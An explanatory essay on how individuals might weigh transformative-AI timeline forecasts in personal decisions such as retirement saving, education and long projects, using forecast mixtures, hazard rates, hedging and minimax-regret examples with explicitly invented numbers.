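# How to Make Personal Decisions When Transformative AI May Arrive Within a Few Years

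## What forecasters expect, and how to turn their forecasts into a personal one

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society so much that plans made for the old conditions stop working as intended. Some researchers and company heads expect it within a few years; others expect it decades from now, or not in this century. The disagreement matters outside the research world because ordinary decisions rest on assumptions about the next thirty or forty years. A worker who pays into a pension assumes that the savings will still buy a living in old age, and a student who borrows for a degree assumes that employers will pay for the skill long enough to clear the debt. Anyone who takes an early date seriously has to judge how far such assumptions still hold before the experts agree.

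Arrival is when transformative AI begins to disrupt the plan in question. A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date of arrival, such as "one chance in five by the end of 2028, one in two by the end of 2033". People with short timelines put a large share of their probability on the next few years. If F(t) is the chance that arrival has happened by date t, the survival probability, S(t) = 1 − F(t), is the chance that it has not. The hazard rate is the chance of arrival in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. It equals the fall in S over the year divided by S at the start of the year. Actuaries use the same two quantities for deaths. A timeline with 10% in each of the next two years has survival probabilities of 90% and then 80%, and hazard rates of 10% and then about 11%, because the second year's 10 points are divided by the remaining 90.

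Forecasters usually predict technical milestones, such as an AI that can replace the researchers at an AI company, rather than arrival in this sense. The same milestone leads to different arrival dates for different plans. On the day a company reaches it, a pension fund still holds the same shares and a nurse's qualification still gets the nurse a job. The pension loses its purpose only if something further happens to prices, ownership, taxes or the pensioner's own survival. A degree loses its value when employers stop paying for what the graduate can do. Licensing rules or slow-moving firms can delay that for years, but it can also happen before the milestone, since an employer who expects good AI next year may stop hiring juniors this year.

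### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that publishes its forecasting models. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI and lose all its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also put the chance of a "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35% to 65%. A TED-AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

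The main new evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their own model forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November, which is a reason to doubt the model as well as to move its dates. They then extrapolated in several ways. Continuing the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027; using self-reported gains in staff productivity gives mid-2028; and their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February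 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on what AI companies report about themselves.

A much larger panel gave far later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary. In this survey, it meant a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave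 an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

The panel's median year was 2050, assuming this agreement comes before 2100, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Multiplying by the panel's 80% chance that it does come before 2100 gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional chance passes 50% in the later 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two separate answers. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2047.

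The same panel also answered a question about AI's impact, which is closer to what a household needs to know. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI's effect on society by 2040 would rank with that of agriculture or the rise of humans, a 35% chance that it would rank with that of electricity, and a 30% chance that it would be smaller. So the panel thought enormous change by 2040 was more likely than AGI, under its strict definition, by 2039. Averages and medians are not strictly comparable, but the gap is a reason not to read "AGI by 2050" as "nothing much before 2050".

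The philosopher Toby Ord falls between the two groups and is less certain than either about the date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and he gives an 80% probability that it arrives in 3 to 100 years. He chose this kind of threshold because plans whose results come after it "are likely to be significantly disrupted".

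Only the November update includes the autumn's results. The LEAP survey closed in May, and Ord's essay uses forecasts made at the start of the year. Surveys of AI researchers are older still, and their answers depend heavily on wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites a 2023 survey in which the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2047. When the question was about the automation of labour instead, the median was more than 69 years later. The two answers are hard to reconcile unless respondents expected capable machines to go largely unused for decades.

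Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI would become capable of developing AI, but disagreed about when. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at the leading laboratories. Laboratory staff see unreleased systems, which could explain the difference, but so could the fact that they chose their jobs partly because they believe in the technology. The interviews cannot separate these two explanations.

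### How one group's dates moved

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are worth following over time because its members publish every revision. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described a future in which AI automates AI research during 2027. That was their mode, the single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the milestone had a 50% chance of arriving, were later. The gap between mode and median is large when a forecast has a long tail. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of it arriving by then. His median was in 2030, and he gave a 10% chance of a date beyond 2050. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median, and so overstated how far the forecasts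 had moved back.

The table separates two milestones, the "automated coder" and the much more demanding TED-AI. An automated coder is an AI good enough at software work that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work.

| Date of forecast | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | Automated coder, Lifland's median | TED-AI, Kokotajlo's median | TED-AI, Lifland's median |
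|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | – | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | – | – |

Eli Lifland's TED-AI median moved almost four years later in nine months, then about a year and a half earlier in the next three. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April reversal mainly to faster progress in coding. The key measure was METR's "time horizon", the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take skilled humans, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

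In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a simpler method that derives a date from a few judgements. Let U be the factor by which AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that U was 2, that U − 1 was doubling every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a U of 20. U − 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, after a correction, a doubling time of 3.5 months, which would make the date November 2027, half a year earlier.

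Starting with the August update, the forecasts explicitly assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Some earlier forecasts may have allowed for government delays, so part of the change between April and August may be due to this assumption. The November forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027 is for yet another milestone, which Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of arriving before 2029.

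Forecasts change even more over longer periods. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Someone who rebuilt their life around each forecast would have done so several times within five years.

### Who had underestimated progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared about 18 months of forecasts with events in October. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had done better but still underestimated it. Mostly only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and their errors were modest. What they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen months.

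Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that in a 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to take until around 2054 to solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class, among the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

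Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. The *AI 2027* scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. On most other measures, progress was slower than the scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that actual progress was about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They later revised this to about 75%, and by August their estimate was 70% to 90%.

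Yet most forecasters in nearly all the groups, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP and employment by now. For a household, this matters at least as much as the mathematics. The record is a reason to give more weight to people who expected fast technical progress, but a much weaker reason to assume that jobs and pensions will change on the same schedule. The record is also short and covers a period in which progress sped up, so anyone who habitually guesses early would have scored well.

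### From several forecasts to one

Turning a published forecast into a personal one takes two corrections before mixing it with others. The first removes the forecaster's conditions. Suppose a reader accepts even odds of TED-AI by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and sees a one-in-five chance of a slowdown that delays it past that date. The chance falls to 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. The second correction allows for the lag between the milestone and its effect on the reader's plan. If the reader gives even odds that TED-AI would disrupt the plan within two years, the chance that it arrives by the end of 2027 and disrupts the plan by the end of 2029 is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. The total chance of disruption by the end of 2029 is somewhat higher, because TED-AI could also arrive in 2028 or 2029 and take effect quickly. A freelance translator and a dentist can reasonably start from the same even odds and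 end with very different timelines, because the lag may differ between their plans.

What remains is a set of conflicting forecasts of the same event, and the simplest way to combine them is a weighted mixture:

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + …, with weights that add up to 1.

The reader can pick a date and average the forecasters' probabilities that the milestone arrives by then, giving each forecaster the weight they deserve. The August forecasts for an automated coder show why this is better than averaging the medians. Kokotajlo gave just under 90% for arrival by January 2030, Lifland 50% and Brendan Halstead 60%. With equal weights, the combined probability is about two-thirds. This method also takes into account Lifland's one-in-ten chance that the milestone comes after October 2070, whereas averaging the three medians gives only a single date, the end of 2028.

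Survey respondents each give only a few points on a probability curve, so analysts have to fill in the rest. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and then aggregate the curves. Both steps involve judgement, so even a survey's headline year depends partly on the analyst's choices.

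No formula determines how much weight to give each forecaster, but track records help. It also helps to check whether the forecasts are independent. Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland in his August estimate of the doubling time, so giving both full weight counts some of the same evidence twice. Ord suggests that a reasonable option is to mix the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, whose medians are very different but whose distributions overlap a good deal.

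The following numbers are invented. They illustrate three views about when transformative AI will arrive that a reader might hold after making both corrections.

| View | Weight | By end-2028 | By end-2033 | By end-2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.3 | 50% | 85% | 95% |
| Middle | 0.4 | 11% | 47% | 80% |
| Slow | 0.3 | 2% | 19% | 65% |
| Mixture | 1.0 | 20% | 50% | 80% |

Changing the weights to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 29%, 60% and 85%. The chance of arrival by 2028 rises by almost half, while the chance by 2050 hardly changes. The choice of which forecasters to trust therefore matters most for plans meant to bring benefits soon, such as a two-year course, and least for judging whether transformative AI will arrive within a working life.

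The arithmetic from here on uses the bottom row as its example forecast, starting from 0% at the end of 2026 and assuming straight lines between the dates. Both the forecast and the views that went into it are invented. The remaining 20% is the probability that transformative AI does not arrive within the period the plan covers.

| End of year | Arrival has happened | Survival probability | Hazard rate during that year |
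|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0% | 100% | – |
| 2027 | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 80% | 11% |
| 2029 | 26% | 74% | 7.5% |
| 2030 | 32% | 68% | 8.1% |
| 2033 | 50% | 50% | 10.7% |
| 2034 | 52% | 48% | 3.5% |
| 2040 | 62% | 38% | 4.5% |
| 2050 | 80% | 20% | 8.1% |

The sudden drops in the hazard rate in 2029 and 2034 are artifacts of the straight lines, but a milder decline would be real. If 2028 ends without arrival, that is evidence against the fast view, and its weight should fall from 0.30 to 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.19. Someone who updates the weights this way becomes less alarmed as years pass without arrival, using the same method throughout.

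### Four outcomes for a person

Two people with the same timeline for transformative AI can have opposite reasons to save, depending on what they think its arrival will bring. Four broad outcomes cover most of what matters to a personal plan.

In the mildest outcome, AI may improve a great deal while wages, prices and institutions stay recognisable, and a pension and a degree remain about as useful as their owners expected. Someone who stopped saving in 2027 would then be poor in 2055. One reason to take this outcome seriously is that AI has had no large effects on employment so far, even though its progress has exceeded most technical forecasts.

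Under shared abundance, output and medicine improve quickly and most people get a share, through cheap goods, public payments or both. Private savings matter less because people without them also live well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that experts expect about 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, against 1.65 million if it is slow. The forecast is of total deaths and doesn't cover who will be able to pay for what.

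AI could also destroy wages while capital keeps its value. Companies would earn more with fewer workers, and the gains would go to whoever owns shares, land or computing hardware. One of Ord's examples of civilisational change, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, would look like this for anyone without savings or public support. A degree would not pay off and people would live on their pension funds, which reverses the advice that shared abundance would suggest.

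Catastrophe means death, or a collapse so complete that neither savings nor skills help. Forecasts of AI harm often concern much smaller events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey conducted that May and June, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%. Most events of that size would leave almost everyone's pension intact, so the 62% is not the chance that saving is pointless. A person has to estimate that chance separately, along with the relative chances of abundance and lost wages. A saver's decision depends far more on those relative chances than on whether the median forecast for transformative AI is 2031 or 2035.

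## Ignoring the forecast, hedging or acting on it

Even with a view of what arrival would bring, a timeline does not settle a decision. That also depends on how much the available choices differ in each outcome. For two choices A and B, the difference in value is

V(A) − V(B) = p₁(a₁ − b₁) + p₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

where p₁ is the probability of the first outcome, and a₁ and b₁ are the payoffs of A and B if it happens, on any scale that measures how well things go for the person choosing. If both choices pay the same in some outcome, its term is zero and it drops out, however likely it is. A worker comparing two pension funds with different fees can leave human extinction out of the comparison, even at a probability of 90%, because it would make both funds equally worthless. A worker choosing between the pension and a holiday cannot. The holiday comes first, so the traveller has had it whatever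 happens afterwards, and the chance of extinction counts in its favour.

The formula uses the same probabilities for both choices, which is reasonable for most household decisions but not for someone whose work might make a catastrophe less likely. The catastrophe still affects that person's comparison, even though it would be equally bad under either choice.

### If everyone ends up rich or dead

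Jeff Kaufman's *Personal AI Planning* (2024) describes taking the forecast into account at work but mostly ignoring it at home. Kaufman, who works on detecting pathogens, thought in November 2024 that AI could bring serious changes within two to five years. He still looked at historical returns and utility prices when deciding to buy more solar panels, booked dance gigs a year or more ahead, saved for retirement and raised his children for roughly the world of the recent past. He reasoned that most scenarios with extremely capable AI look either very good or very bad. "If we all become rich, or dead", he wrote, having saved or parented with more foresight would make little difference. His personal decisions matter most if AI turns out to be perhaps only as transformative as the internet, so he plans mainly for that.

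Boaz Barak, a professor who works on AI safety at an AI company, gives similar advice in *You will be OK*. He argues that if there is a probability X of doom that a person cannot influence, the person should concentrate on the remaining 1 − X. A commenter made the same point in reply to Annapurna's (2026) forum post, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, writing that someone who sees an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%.

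That is true, but the plan must not require giving up too much now. Suppose a precaution means giving up c today in every outcome and brings a benefit g with probability q. It is worth taking only if q × g is greater than c, so at 20% the benefit must be more than five times what is given up. A high chance of death therefore does count against saving, which Kaufman's argument overlooks. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years above 50%. He has not paid into his retirement account for a decade, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*. With a 50% chance of surviving, a contribution is worth making only if it would be worth more than twice as much to him later as the same money is worth now. That depends on what he would otherwise do with the money,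 so we can't tell from his forecast alone whether he is right to stop.

The main reply to Kaufman is that "rich, or dead" leaves out futures in which a person's circumstances when transformative AI arrives matter enormously. One reader, commenting on *Personal AI Planning*, asked whether a person would live until medicine could greatly extend life, whether they could afford the treatment, and whether they would be well placed in a future grab for resources. Whether someone lives for a million years could depend on the answers, so the reader saw reasons to give health, money and power more priority than usual.

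An example shows how much such futures can matter. Suppose that spending a sum today is worth 1 whatever happens, while saving it is worth 2 in an ordinary future and nothing if everyone is rich or dead. With a 50% chance of an ordinary future, the two choices tie, because saving is equally likely to be worth 1 more or 1 less than spending. Now suppose that 10 points of probability move from "rich or dead" to a future in which wages collapse, capital keeps its value, and the same savings are worth 6. Saving is then better on average by 0.5 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.6. Kaufman's decision to save is still right in this example, but its whole advantage comes from an outcome he leaves out.

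The result depends on the 10% probability and the payoff of 6, and people disagree about both. Barak expects AI to turn out well or badly for nearly everyone together, which leaves little probability for anything in between. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) give more weight to a future in which many people lose their jobs to AI and those with little savings cannot support themselves. On the payoff, L Rudolf L (2024) argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that people who hold significant capital when AI replaces labour will keep a permanent advantage. *Thoughts on the eve of AGI* (2025) summarises Daniel Kokotajlo's reasoning that money may stop mattering, or that everyone may have so much that extra savings add little happiness.

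The reply is weaker when it relies on the million years, because a payoff that large can make any small probability decisive, whichever choice it favors. If a tiny chance of buying a longer life justifies hoarding money, an equally tiny chance that the same money would help prevent extinction justifies giving it away. The commenter admitted to not living by the argument, partly because they believed AI progress would probably stall before such breakthroughs. The argument still supports a more modest claim, that a person should not assign zero probability to futures in which savings or health matter more than they do today.

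Kaufman allowed for exceptions. He would think hard about career advice if his children were older, and he had become a bit more willing to put off treatment for his joints in case medicine improved quickly. He also thought the solar panels might have been a mistake, because they tied up money he could have kept available.

### Comparing three policies

In this section, transformative AI arrives "early" if it comes before a plan would have paid off, and "late" if it comes afterwards or not at all. Ignoring the forecast means planning as if AI will arrive late, and acting fully on it means planning as if it will arrive early. Most decisions also allow a hedge, which gives up some payoff in the likelier outcome to limit the loss in the other. The payoffs below are invented.

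| Policy | Payoff if early | Payoff if late | Expected payoff at 20% chance of early arrival | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0 | 10 | **8.0** | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Hedge | 5 | 8 | 7.4 | **6.5** | 5.6 |
| Act fully | 8 | 0 | 1.6 | 4.0 | **6.4** |

Let p be the chance of early arrival. A person who switches from ignoring to hedging gains 5 if arrival is early and loses 2 if it is late. The switch has a positive expected value when 5p > 2(1 − p), or when p is above 2/7 (about 29%). Switching from hedging to acting fully gains another 3 if arrival is early but loses 8 if it is late, so it is worthwhile only when p is above 8/11 (about 73%). Hedging is therefore best when p is between about 29% and 73%.

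The three probabilities in the table are the example forecast's chances of arrival by the end of 2028, 2033 and 2050. With these payoffs, a person could consistently ignore the forecast for a plan that pays off by 2028, hedge one that needs until 2033 and act fully on one that needs until 2050. The switch from ignoring to hedging comes with plans that need until mid-2030, and the switch to acting fully comes with plans that need until late 2046. A pension that matures in 2050 may have different payoffs, so the example is not advice to abandon one. If wages collapse and capital keeps its value, the pension pays well after arrival, and ignoring the forecast would have a payoff well above 0 even if AI arrives early.

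Small disagreements about the forecast matter little here. Giving half the weight to the fast view raised the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 from 20% to 29%, almost exactly the threshold at which ignoring the forecast and hedging tie. At 29%, ignoring it has an expected payoff of 7.10 and hedging has one of 7.13. When it is hard to tell which side of a threshold the true probability is on, choosing the wrong option usually lowers the expected payoff only slightly.

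The hedge does well because its payoffs are better than an average of the two extremes. Tossing a coin to decide whether to ignore the forecast or act on it fully would give an average of 4 if AI arrives early and 5 if it arrives late, while the hedge gives 5 and 8. Hedges like this exist where the first few precautions bring most of the benefit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, finds this pattern in spending. Bringing some pleasures forward can be worthwhile, but the returns fall quickly, so a person who sacrifices much of an ordinary future gets little good experience in exchange. Mowshowitz considers an AI catastrophe very likely if people build artificial general intelligence soon, but he still recommends saving most, though not all, of the usual amount for retirement and doing the most important "bucket list" items early.

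*What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which each preparation should be worth doing even if nothing transformative happens for fifteen years. A step that passes might have payoffs of 5 and 10, which is at least as good as ignoring the forecast in both outcomes. Such a step needs no forecast to justify it, and because it gives up nothing, it is not a hedge in the sense used here. The test guards well against talking oneself into precautions that give up too much, but it would also rule out the hedge in the table, which is the best choice at a 50% chance of early arrival.

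### Choosing without trusting the probabilities

People who distrust every number in the forecasts can use minimax regret, a rule that does without them. The regret of a choice in a given outcome is the best payoff available in that outcome minus the payoff of that choice, and the rule is to pick the choice with the smallest worst-case regret. Ignoring the forecast has a regret of 8 if transformative AI arrives early and 0 if it arrives late. Hedging has regrets of 3 and 2, and acting fully has regrets of 0 and 10. The largest regrets are therefore 8, 3 and 10, so hedging is the best choice under this rule.

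Because minimax regret doesn't use probabilities, it selects this hedge even when the chance of early arrival is 1%, where ignoring the forecast has an expected payoff of 9.9 and hedging about 8.0. Its choice can also change when a new option is added, even if that option isn't selected. Suppose a person could also borrow heavily and spend everything before arrival, with a payoff of 20 if arrival is early and −5 if it is late. The largest regrets become 20 for ignoring, 15 for hedging, 12 for acting fully and 15 for borrowing. Minimax regret now selects acting fully, although the payoffs of the original three policies haven't changed.

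Most people know enough not to treat probabilities of 1% and 99% alike. Someone who trusts the forecasts only roughly can choose a range that reflects their beliefs, say 15% to 60%, and check how far each policy could fall short of the best expected payoff within it. Ignoring the forecast could fall short by up to 2.2, hedging by about 1 and acting on it fully by 7.3, so hedging is still the best choice by this measure.

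Some choices are hard to split. A family that cannot decide between two countries gains little by living partly in each, and a half-finished professional qualification may not lead to a job. Suppose the hedge has a payoff of only 2 if arrival is early and 4 if it is late. Its expected payoff is then 4 − 2p, where p is the probability of early arrival. Ignoring the forecast beats hedging when p is below 75%, and acting fully on it beats hedging when p is above 40%. Because these ranges overlap, at least one of the two extremes beats the hedge at every probability. The extremes tie when p is 10/18, or about 56%, where each has an expected payoff of 4.4 and the hedge has 2.9.

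A person using minimax regret would still choose this poor hedge, because its regret is 6 in both outcomes, while the extremes have maximum regrets of 8 and 10. Even the coin toss would be better, since it averages 4 and 5 in the two outcomes, compared with 2 and 4 for the hedge. Before choosing a compromise because it feels safe, a person should therefore check that it keeps a good part of what each extreme offers.

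### The case for carrying on as usual

People who ignore AI forecasts can point to many that have failed. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that in 1965 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. Ten years ago Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Radiologists now use AI widely, and the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that US regulators have cleared. But demand for radiologists has risen, and some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month. A student who followed Hinton's advice would have avoided a profession that now has a shortage of workers.

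The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu explain such errors by distinguishing tasks from jobs. Detecting an abnormality on a scan is one task in a radiologist's job, which also includes checking the abnormality against the patient's history, judging how urgent it is, communicating the result and signing the report. A forecaster can therefore be right that AI will detect abnormalities but wrong that it will replace radiologists.

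Employers have also changed more slowly than the technology. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that in early November the four-week average of new US unemployment claims was 195,000, the lowest on record. He cites the writer Richard Hanania's reasons why managers might keep staff whose work AI can do, such as having someone to share the blame when things go wrong. The labour economist Guy Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects the overall change to take years and probably decades, though it may come quickly in particular roles. When CyrilB (2025) asked *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?*, one forum member answered that "99% business as usual" would be good enough for most people for several years. Even if AI could automate nearly all fully remote jobs in 6 to 8 years, he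 expected it to take another 5 to 20 years to displace most workers.

Responding to every alarm can also leave a person worse off than ignoring them all. Mowshowitz recalls that staff at the RAND Corporation, who worked on US nuclear strategy, saved nothing for retirement because they expected to die before reaching it. Religious believers have often made poor decisions because they expected Judgment Day on a particular date. Suppose a person hears ten equally convincing alarms in a lifetime and one proves right. With the payoffs in the table, ignoring all ten brings a total of 90, hedging against all ten brings 77, and acting fully on all ten brings 8.

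Ordinary life has value even if transformative AI arrives early. Mowshowitz thinks that living as if there were no tomorrow can be fun for a day or a month but not for years, and that people unprepared for a normal future will find this stressful. *A defence of slowness at the end of the world* makes the more personal case that believing everything will change in two years makes it harder to be happy for a friend who gets engaged, because its author wants to share the friend's hope of decades together.

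To include this benefit in the table, suppose that ignoring and hedging each gain 2 points if arrival is early, since a modest hedge leaves most of ordinary life intact. Their early payoffs rise to 2 and 7. The threshold between ignoring and hedging stays at 29%, but the threshold for acting fully rises from 73% to 89%. The value of a normal life is therefore a strong argument against staking everything on an early date, but a weak one against moderate precautions.

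The record of failed predictions is also weaker support for ignoring the forecast than it looks. Hinton was wrong about the job, but much less wrong about the technology, and most forecasters have recently underestimated technical progress. A list of past alarms could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to write it. People also treat some predictions as failures before their deadlines have passed. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Unemployment has not moved visibly towards that range, but the period runs until May 2030.

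A low layoff rate also doesn't measure how hard it is to find work. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied, a shortfall of about 4.5%, according to research described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The shortfall came from slower hiring rather than layoffs. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI heavily, but it hardly changed across the wider economy. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. Whatever the cause, carrying on as usual has been safer for people who already have a job than for those trying to get their first one.

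The investment bank Goldman Sachs expects the calm in the job market to last about another year before AI displaces more workers. One of its economists estimates that the transition could displace up to 9% of workers, and that automation reduces employment mostly during downturns. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover afterwards. If AI follows the same pattern, low layoffs in a growing economy are weak evidence about what will happen in the next recession.

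Even a slow transition can take up most of someone's working life. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* cites estimates that output per worker in England rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Many people worked their whole careers without receiving a fuller share of the gains.

Carrying on as usual also assumes that a person already has a settled life. In a reply to Barak, one commenter objected that young adults are setting the patterns of their lives for the first time and have no default. A 45-year-old with a secure job can often put off changes for a year and lose little, but a 19-year-old who follows the path that worked for their parents is committing years to a plan that works out only if transformative AI arrives late.

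## When it is rational to plan around a date

The 19-year-old choosing a course and the 45-year-old paying into a pension both have to decide how many years a plan should cover, but a probability distribution over arrival dates does not give them a single number. They may be tempted to pick one year and work backwards from it. That year is then a planning date, meaning that they treat it as the plan's deadline regardless of the rest of the distribution.

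In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord says he thinks planning around a date is usually a mistake, partly because experts disagree. Someone who settles on a narrow range of years has to believe that equally well-informed people with other views are almost certainly wrong, but in ordinary disagreements the other side turns out to be right about half the time. Many of the experts also have wide distributions themselves. Ord reads Kokotajlo's forecast from the start of 2026 as a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. The next term is the most likely, but transformative AI will probably not arrive during it. Someone who plans only for that term has no hedge against an earlier arrival and makes no use of the extra time if arrival comes later.

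### How much a long project loses

Ord's main example is writing a book. After publishing *The Precipice*, on threats to humanity's survival, he thought there was no time to write another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A book needs about five years to have a real impact, counting planning, the contract, writing, the publisher's schedule and a year or more for readers to take it up. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. Because a new book would come too late in those cases, it keeps 80% of the value he would have given it if he had ignored AI.

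A project that yields V after n years, and nothing if transformative AI arrives first, has an expected value of V × S(n), where S(n) is the probability that transformative AI has not arrived after n years. Under the example forecast, which is more pessimistic than Ord's, a one-year project starting at the end of 2026 keeps 90% of its value, a five-year project 62% and a ten-year project about 45%. The five-year project is the better choice if it yields at least 0.90/0.62, or about 1.5 times, as much as the one-year project. The ten-year project has to yield twice as much. Even on the "fast" view from the first section, the five-year project needs to yield only 2.6 times as much.

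Ord thinks much larger advantages are fairly common. In 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says it is not unusual for a longer project to have ten times the impact of anything a person could do quickly. His examples are Giving What We Can, an organisation he co-founded in 2009 that has persuaded more than 10,000 people to give to charity, and AI governance, a field that barely existed ten years ago.

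Both of those examples succeeded, so they are a poor guide to the average. Suppose a long project achieves ten times as much as a short one when it succeeds, but only one in five long projects succeeds, while the short one always does. The long project's expected value is then twice the short one's. On the example forecast, that advantage is enough to justify a five-year project and makes a ten-year project roughly break even. On the fast view, it justifies neither. Ord's overall estimate is more modest than his examples. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for AI, and that the other half should switch to something shorter.

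In the book example, the whole benefit also comes at once, five years from now. A book that does equal good in each of the ten years from 2032 to 2041 keeps only about 44% of its value under the example forecast, because transformative AI arriving in 2035 would cut off most of the benefit. Fields and organisations, which Ord mentions alongside books, usually do good over even longer periods.

Some people recommend a cut-off instead. A contributor to *AI tweets*, a LessWrong discussion, advises people whose plan pays off more than three years from now to consider a different one. A strict cut-off treats the survival probability as 100% for three years and zero afterwards. In the example forecast, that probability is 74% after three years and 68% after four, so the cut-off rules out a four-year plan that keeps about two-thirds of its value. Using the cut-off loses little value when a short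 plan is nearly as good as the long one, but a lot when no short plan comes close.

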